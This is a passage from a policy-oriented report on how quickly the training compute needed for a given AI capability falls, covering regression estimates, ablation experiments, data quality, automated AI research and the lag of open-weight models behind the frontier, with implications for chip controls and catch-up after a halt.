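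As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, working out their training compute by hand. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on the index. That elevenfold reduction is equivalent to about 46-fold a year. This estimate doesn't depend on a fitted line, but it uses only one pair of models, chosen partly because both were unusually efficient for their time.

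### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, challenged the analysis in a public exchange with Scher. He first suspected that the result came mostly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, a later developer with ordinary methods would seem to have made great progress merely by wasting less compute.

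Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he thought the drop in the mean was large for removing two models. He also said he preferred the median.

The rerun doesn't undermine Shah's suggestion to report one figure for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and another for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The second figure would probably be lower, and it would be more useful for predicting what happens after a halt if the halted developers are the efficient ones. But those three companies publish little about their compute, so there isn't much data to calculate it from.

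Shah also argued that the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. Depending on which models Scher included, the estimated rate at a single score could be as low as 1.15-fold a year or higher than a quadrillion-fold. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number, but replied that even the low results were mostly above the threefold rate he had previously believed. He added that he should never have applied a figure for pre-training to progress as a whole. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

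They also discussed whether index scores measure the same thing over time. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. Both would make a recent small model look more capable than it is, and Scher accepted them as important limitations. A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons should therefore be careful with these rates, since a model can match an older one on a public index and still be worse at other tasks.

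Scher and Shah disagreed more about inference. Reasoning models get better scores partly by doing more work on each question, so higher inference costs offset some of the apparent saving in training. In Scher's Qwen comparison, the newer model produced about seven times as much text to complete the index, and he estimates that the run cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risks because the sums are small, and he cites a study in which a successful software exploit cost about $24. Shah replied that current models are still far from catastrophic capabilities, and that inference costs do matter for the hardest economically valuable tasks.

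Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different outsiders. Someone who wants to break into one computer can easily run ten times as much inference, but a state that wants to run thousands of copies of a model for research may still need more chips.

### A forecast that nobody can score as written

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In their exchange, Scher and Shah each predicted the least compute needed to reach a score of 65 a year after that release. Scher's central estimate was 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah's was about 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Shah added that the index would probably overstate what he means by catch-up progress.

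The date has passed, but a score of 65 no longer represents the same level of performance. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index because the best models were nearing the maximum score, and top scores dropped from 73 to 50, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three of the tests with harder versions, removed another and changed the weights. After a further update on 6 August, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 63. The index has since moved to version 5.0.1, which uses nine tests.

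The forecast could still be useful if someone gave the ten original tests to recent small models, or replaced the score of 65 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on a current version of the index. Both approaches also require trustworthy compute figures for the small models, and these are often missing.

Parameter counts are not a good substitute for training compute, because a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. In August 2026 Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, had come within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. If the model uses all its parameters for every token and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5, the training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is above the top of both men's intervals, so the model's small size would make catch-up progress look faster than its training compute suggests. To match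 Shah's central estimate, Alibaba would have to have used only about 1.9 trillion tokens. A model weaker than Qwen 3.8 27B might well match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with less training compute.

### Compute at the frontier and below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied the regression method to 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. With y as the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and c as training compute, their equation is

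ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ c + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures improvements that all developers share. The developer effect captures what a particular company does better than others, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The compute behind the best model in their data grew about 5,000-fold, more than any efficiency gain they measured. They conclude that a company or country is unlikely to keep a lead without better access to compute. If this is right, chip controls should work well to keep outsiders from advancing the frontier.

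The estimated savings are much larger well below the frontier. Among the main developers, the least training compute used to reach a score of about 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this fall. With smaller developers included, the fall was almost 8,000-fold. If each fall took two years, compute fell about 7-fold per year among the main developers and about 90-fold per year with smaller developers included.

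That number probably leaves out a good deal of compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining what remained on the larger model's outputs, but the count covers only the smaller model. An outsider could save this much, but only if they can obtain a suitable larger model.

The shared gain was 7.5-fold between the first and last of the study's three periods. Measured between the midpoints of those periods, that is about 3.4-fold a year, close to the historical baseline. But the estimate is fragile. All of the gain came between the first and second periods. When the researchers included only the major developers, their coefficients implied a shared gain of 2.2-fold, which was not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

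Developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as the group of small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as that group. Even within one company, models in the top tenth were at least 41 times as efficient as those in the bottom tenth. If much of the know-how behind these differences stays secret, an outsider will catch up more slowly than the waiting-time formula implies.

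The compute figures for frontier models are uncertain, though. For 16 models, mostly large closed ones, Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The estimate for GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the 5,000-fold growth. When they repeated the analysis without these 16 models, they still found that compute was the main driver. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which they estimate was trained with 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, about 80 times as much as Llama 2 70B, the best model from the first period.

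But this is about 16 times the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP given earlier for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The figures probably differ because the researchers' formula multiplies the training tokens by all of a model's parameters, whereas V3 uses only about one in eighteen of its parameters for each token. With the lower figure, V3 would have taken about five times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute could explain far less of the improvement between them. The same problem may be why DeepSeek looks so inefficient in their results. The finding that compute dominates at the frontier therefore deserves less confidence than the size of the dataset suggests.

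### Companies choose how much compute to use

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic problem. Companies normally test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train. If the quality of the methods influences that decision, the regression can't properly separate the effect of the methods from that of compute.

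The bias can make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, their models are better for both reasons. The dataset records only the amount of training data, so the regression attributes some of the benefit of better methods to data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If companies with excellent methods instead use less data because they can beat their competitors without it, more data will seem to help less than it does, and the estimate will be too high.

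Whitfill simulated the effect using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, with the true improvement set at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the hidden quality of the methods had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed methods vary between companies, and he warns against taking their exact size seriously.

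Some evidence also suggests that the bias in the real data is upward. The exponent that relates data to loss is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed and vary only the amount of data, but about 0.04 in the regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so the rate could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

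If a ninefold error in the rate applied to compute as a whole, the requirement would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and an outsider with a 500-fold shortfall would wait about half a century. Direct comparisons between models make such a slow rate hard to believe. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores much higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, uses this family of models to estimate that the requirement falls 2- to 5-fold a year.

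Mertens and colleagues' developer effects deal with part of Whitfill's problem, because they remove any advantage a company has throughout the period. They don't help if a company discovers a better method and changes the size of its next model as a result. Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every estimate from released models. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments would be the best next source of evidence.

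### What the missing data do to the estimates

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release many of the most capable models but seldom say how much compute they used. Leaving these models out can make progress look faster or slower than it was. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in Grok 3's range of scores. It may have taken less compute than Grok 3, in which case including it would have made the line start lower and fall less steeply. But the same companies may also have trained small, efficient models that would have set new records, and leaving those out makes progress look too slow. Shah thinks this second effect is usually larger, though nobody can check without the companies' compute figures.

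Post-training causes errors in both directions too. The 2024 baseline leaves it out, so it misses any gains from teaching models to reason. Scher's index scores include those gains, but his compute figures mostly cover pre-training alone. A model with a lot of post-training therefore appears to have needed less compute than it did. Scher guesses that post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in his data, with exceptions such as Grok 4. The error will grow as developers use more compute for post-training.

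Ho looked for separate estimates of post-training progress and found very little. Anthropic once estimated it at threefold a year, but called the figure informal and did not explain it. A study of early reasoning models found a gain equivalent to roughly ten times as much training compute on some science and mathematics tests, but this was a single jump and may not repeat every year.

Prices offer a partial check, since they don't depend on knowing the training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in 2025 work that Scher cites, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. When they included only open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware, the fall was about threefold a year. Scher takes this as weak evidence for a lower rate than his own. The evidence is weak because it concerns the cost of running models, which can fall at a different speed from the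 cost of training them.

In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed most of these estimates, including Scher's, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". He accepted that Whitfill's criticism might be devastating for his own earlier paper. His best guess was still that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. For the outsider with a 500-fold shortfall, that interval implies a wait of about 19 months to nine years.

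These estimates agree more than their headline numbers suggest. Ho's guess of 10, Shah's forecast of 13 and Scher's overall figure of 20 each fall well within the others' intervals, and all three researchers think threefold is too low for recent catch-up progress. But they drew on much of the same data, so an error in the compute figures or test scores would affect all three estimates. The ranges in the table are the researchers' own and are not all the same type of statistical range.

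| Estimate | Period of the models | Fall in compute needed | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 3-fold a year (1.5 to 64) | Pre-training only, measured by text prediction |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | Up to 2025 | 6-fold a year (1 to 50) | The most capable models at release, without distilled ones |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, fixed-score check | Up to 2025 | 10-fold a year (2 to 400) | Catch-up within narrow bands of capability |
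| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | 16-fold a year | Catch-up on a ten-test index, with gains from post-training but little of its compute |
| Scher, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | 57-fold a year | The same, with more weight on some scores |
| Scher, overall judgement | Recent years and the next | 20-fold a year (2 to 200) | Catch-up, also considering other studies |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared gain | 2022–2025 | 7.5-fold in total, about 3.4-fold a year | Improvements common to all developers, without reasoning models |
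| Mertens and colleagues, modest score | 2023–2025 | 50-fold in total, or 8,000-fold with small developers | The cheapest model to score about 15%, including developers' own techniques |
| Ho, overall judgement | Recent years | 10-fold a year (2 to 50) | All training, including post-training and better data |

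## Experiments on where efficiency gains come from

Researchers can use released models to estimate how quickly training requirements have fallen, but not what would happen if frontier training runs stopped growing. Methods improved while the largest runs grew about fourfold a year, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depended on that growth. Some methods may save the same share of compute in small and large runs, so an outsider with a small cluster would get the full benefit. Others may save much compute only in very large runs. If most past gains came from these methods, small outsiders have benefited less than the estimates suggest, and progress should slow once runs stop growing. Researchers can investigate this by training models and changing one thing at a time.

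### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Hans Gundlach, who also led the Meek Models paper, and six colleagues ran ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach's team replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how many times as much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain of the newer component.

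| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09-fold |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

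Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, an optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights, and position encoding gives the network information about word order. Each of the changes to these components reduces the compute required by less than half.

The combined saving is also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The researchers compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to a Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was only 7.9-fold. For four of the changes made since 2017, multiplying gives 3.55-fold, but the measured saving was 1.33-fold. The researchers compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit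 the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The total saving comes to about 76-fold when it includes other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The historical baseline implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

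### Savings that grow with the size of the run

The researchers' explanation is that the Transformer saves more compute in larger runs. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, then fitted a scaling law to each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. They estimate a 77-fold difference at the training budgets typical of 2017.

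Both scaling laws have the same form as the one in the Meek Models paper. They share a minimum loss, but the exponent is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The saving in compute is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C^0.39, and each tenfold increase in C multiplies it by about 2.4.

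The other change that matters more in large runs is how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Influential 2020 advice, known as Kaplan scaling after its lead author, put too much compute into model size. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase model size and training data at the same rate. The two recommendations give similar results at some smaller scales but diverge in large runs.

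The researchers extrapolate to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimate a total compute saving of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan scaling accounts for 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction for another 3.7-fold, or about 1,300-fold together. The remaining changes add only 2.6-fold. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and find that the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving over the same years might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year at the frontier, where training budgets grew.

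In the earlier worked example, a halted developer's last run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an outsider can afford 10²⁴, which is 500 times less. Suppose someone then discovers a method that makes a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as good as one 500 times larger. If the saving is the same at every scale, the outsider can immediately match the halted developer's last model. But if the saving grows with compute as the Transformer's did, it is 500^0.39, or about 11, times smaller at the outsider's scale. The method then makes the outsider's run as good as one about 45 times larger, which is still about 11 times smaller than the developer's last run.

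How much an outsider benefits from these gains depends on the absolute amount of compute they have, and today's chips provide plenty by historical standards. In a year, the sixteen H100s from the opening section could perform 15 times as many operations as the reconstruction's 2023 compute budget. Their owner already saves a very large amount of compute by using a Transformer, but would be at a disadvantage with future methods that only work well in much larger runs.

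*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the result to a world in which compute stops growing. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, it compares the savings from 2017 to 2025 for a developer whose compute grew with the frontier (21,400-fold) and for one who always had 10¹⁸ FLOP (155-fold). These are yearly gains of about 3.3-fold and 1.9-fold. At the slower rate, an outsider would need almost ten years to make up a 500-fold shortfall in compute. Even that may be optimistic, because most of the 155-fold saving comes from the Transformer, and there may not be another discovery like it.

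### How far the small runs can support the conclusion

The LSTM runs all used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate across five orders of magnitude and are very sensitive to the measured exponents. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total saving could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves held to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Less cautious ways of varying the gap give a range from 17-fold to over two million. The main source of the saving is more certain than its size, because the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in these tests.

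The comparison could also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The main experiments ran for three days on eight older Nvidia chips, which would not have allowed an exhaustive search for them at every size.

However, efficiency gains could depend on scale more than the reconstruction assumes. The researchers treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites two later studies that found savings of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the saving, but both found that it grows with compute.

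The most serious gap is that the researchers didn't test better training data themselves and excluded post-training and everything developed after 2023. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards successes and so needs a model that already succeeds at some tasks. Forethought therefore thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scales, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

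### Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already proposed a similar division in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call a method compute-independent if it gives similar benefits in small and large runs, and compute-dependent if it helps greatly in large runs but does little, or even harms performance, in small ones. The University of Chicago researchers tested five methods on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In their results, a number below 1 means the method wasted compute.

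| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

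Josephson, who co-wrote the study, discusses it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), an article for Epoch AI's newsletter. He compares the 3.5-fold combined gain with savings of 10- to 50-fold or more from compute-dependent methods, which he estimates provided perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He expects chip controls to slow progress by making these methods harder to find and test, but not to stop it, because the smaller gains will continue.

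The experiments support only part of this. Neither of the compute-dependent methods beat the baseline at either model size, so the estimates of large savings come from the researchers' reading of earlier papers. The supposedly compute-independent gains also fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size. With only two sizes and a fixed number of training steps, it's hard to know whether this decline would continue. If it did, these methods would help small actors most. That would strengthen the case that gains depend on scale, but weaken the researchers' division between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods.

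A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* objected that multi-query attention mainly reduces the memory and time needed to run a model, so a test of training loss doesn't measure its main benefit. The commenter's more important objection was to Josephson's claim that the largest advances had required a lot of compute to develop. The commenter pointed out that researchers first demonstrated the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of a frontier run in 2025. A method can save the most compute in large runs even if it was discovered in a small one.

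### The compute needed to discover a method

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* directly examines how much compute it takes to discover algorithmic innovations. Barnett listed 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found the paper that introduced each one. Where possible, he added up the compute used to train every model in that research, including those in ablations, and estimated the total speed of the hardware.

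The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and one machine with eight chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a single H100 could repeat all its training in a little over a day. Other discoveries need a lot of hardware but very little computation. ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, took negligible computation but used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation, often because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so testing them doesn't require a full training run.

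Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. Limiting them to either the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, or eight H100s would have excluded only about half. Even these strict caps would probably have less effect in practice, since researchers could run their chips for longer or design experiments that need less compute. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival states, which already have enough hardware for it.

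His totals leave out failed experiments, much of the later work needed to confirm that a method works at scale, and unpublished innovations at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study also counts innovations without weighting them by how much they save, so losing half of them could mean losing very little of the benefit or most of it. The Transformer could have been developed under either cap, which is some reason to think that the half that needed less compute includes valuable discoveries.

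The compute needed to develop an innovation is also rising. Among innovations that took a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continued, the median innovation would need 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s in 2028. The outsider in the worked example would then use a year's compute on the experiments for one typical innovation. Barnett thinks caps at these levels might slow progress, although scarcity could also push researchers towards methods that need less compute to develop.

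Scale dependence makes it harder, but not impossible, to discover better methods with little compute. Forethought points out that a method whose advantage grows with compute is easier to notice in larger runs. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM with today's compute budgets, but in a small run the effects of other settings might hide the difference. Someone limited to small runs has to extrapolate. This can work well, as when OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But Ho's essay for Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

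The LessWrong commenter accepts that less compute would slow research and guesses that a fivefold cut would roughly halve the pace of progress. If the compute needed for a capability had been falling 10-fold a year, it would then fall about 3.2-fold a year. The outsider with a 500-fold shortfall would still reach the capability, but after 5.4 years instead of 2.7.

### Why the observed rates are so much faster

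Estimates from released models centre on efficiency gains of roughly 10- to 20-fold a year, compared with about 2-fold in Gundlach's reconstruction. Ho illustrates the puzzle by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At 10-fold a year, the newer methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models are not very different in design.

Better data could explain much of the efficiency gains. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, contrasts Llama 2, trained mostly on random web pages, with Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 is probably better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but few people care about that ability and the usual tests don't measure it.

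In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven published training recipes with seven public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold compared with the 2019 data, while the newer recipe reduced it only 3.7-fold.

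Using the new data and new recipe together gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold shortfall would last almost 14 years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, which overstates their combined effect, as in Gundlach's ablations.

Gains from better data may also favour small actors. Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection helps a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. If so, someone training a small model can benefit from better selection even when frontier models do not improve. But most of these text collections come from the same archive of web pages, and developers cannot keep improving the selection forever.

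Distillation can produce much larger savings than selection. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model called BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. As with Minitron 4B, this saves compute only for someone who already has the larger model. Synthetic data also often relies on a stronger model. After a halt, outsiders could still use existing models to help them approach the old frontier, but those models would be less useful for going beyond it.

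Ho thinks data and scale dependence both matter but isn't sure they fully explain the observed rates of progress. Some studies found rapid progress even after trying to exclude distilled models. Scale dependence also doesn't easily explain why models improved over the year before his essay, when training compute grew little. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

The experimental rates of 1.6- to 2-fold a year are therefore too low to serve as forecasts of catch-up progress. The experiments leave out post-training and most synthetic data, and they don't test programming or complex problem-solving, where targeted data might help most. But they show that published improvements in network design alone could not have given a small actor the 10- or 20-fold yearly compute savings seen in released models. The rest must come largely from data, other models, post-training and larger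 runs, or reflect errors in the estimates.

### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do research could reduce the dependence on compute if they found better methods through small experiments. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a simple version of this in March 2026. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* recounts that an AI agent (a model that can carry out a series of actions by itself) tested about 700 changes to a small training program on a single H100. In two days it found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11%. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) said this was little more than AutoML, an existing family of automated searches for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that some of those methods were much weaker, and that the agent could also read research papers and form hypotheses.

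Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the company's system trained a small model to the previous best loss 1.3 times as fast. The company was reporting on its own product, and the task had a clear score. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* says that convincing evaluations are still lacking. To help provide one, Prime Intellect gave 18 frontier models a total of 153 attempts to improve the optimiser in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each attempt used eight H200 chips for up to eight days, which someone with sixteen H100s could roughly match.

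Agents seem most useful on budgets like these. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, describes agents as outperforming human researchers when the budget for a problem is small and underperforming them when it is large. An outsider with few skilled researchers might therefore gain more from agents than a leading company does. Agents may also be good at improving training data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who says many past improvements in training data are the sort that automated researchers could find by trying different data and measuring the results.

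Evidence that overall progress is speeding up is weak so far. In August 2026 METR collected historical records for seven optimisation problems, including nanoGPT, image classification and chess software, and found no clear acceleration. Only some of these problems concern training AI models, and public records would not show progress inside companies.

Automation could make research depend more on compute, because both the AI agents and their experiments need chips. The LessWrong commenter guesses that a fivefold cut in compute would slow fully automated research about 3.5-fold, compared with twofold for human researchers. A halted jurisdiction with most of the world's chips would keep its advantage in research only if it allowed the research to continue.

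Researchers also disagree about how far automated research could go with a fixed amount of compute. Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck because past software gains depended so much on larger training runs, though he doesn't rule out rapid acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow progress, but that progress could still accelerate. Forethought's earlier notes argue that, because gains depend on scale, past progress could lead us to expect either too much or too little. Progress with fixed compute has been slower than it looked, but today's much larger budgets might allow discoveries that smaller ones could not.

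If gains the size of Karpathy's multiplied, about 20 of them a year would reduce training requirements tenfold. An agent that found one in two days would easily exceed that pace if it kept succeeding at the same rate. But the ablations suggest that the gains would not multiply fully, and the easiest improvements to a small training program are likely to run out.

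## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail the frontier

Estimates of catch-up progress rely on training compute figures that many developers keep secret. The lag between closed and open-weight models is easier to measure because this requires only release dates and test scores. The lag reflects everything that helps open-weight developers keep up, including better methods, larger clusters and training on the leading models' outputs, but it can't show how much each contributes.

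### From scores to months

An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time from when a closed model first matched or beat its score to its own release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this measure to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

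By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points more than the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The lag in months doesn't depend on this gap in scores, so GLM-5.2 would still have been 3.4 months behind if Fable 5 had scored 80.

The gap in score between closed and open-weight models can grow while the time lag stays the same. If closed models gain one point a month and open-weight models follow the same path four months later, the gap is four points. If closed models start gaining two points a month and the lag is still four months, the gap grows to eight points.

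For containing a dangerous capability, the lag is the more useful measure, while the score gap matters more for preserving a lead.

A lag can be measured only after an open-weight model catches up. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1 passed several of its scores 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025, and the researchers count this as the lag in January. The measure does not yet include scores that only closed models have reached, and those gaps could turn out to be longer.

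### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI measures the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), or 7 index points (interval 0 to 14). The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

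Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11 points). To measure the lag on each day, it took the best open-weight model available, found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The lag therefore grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

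The result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that was probably worse could therefore still count as equal. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

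A six-month lag also fits the score gap better than a four-month lag. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure is the time until test results no longer clearly separate an open-weight model from a closed one, which happens before the two are equally good.

Epoch AI describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger than the earlier one. This is weak evidence that the lag grew, because Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates and four months is well within the first estimate's interval.

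The lag looks longer on cyber tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, and scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Both tests are much narrower than the ECI, so they don't show that the overall lag grew from four months to seven after May.

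### Tests by the British and American governments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks. The easiest could be done by a technically minded novice, and the hardest take a security expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

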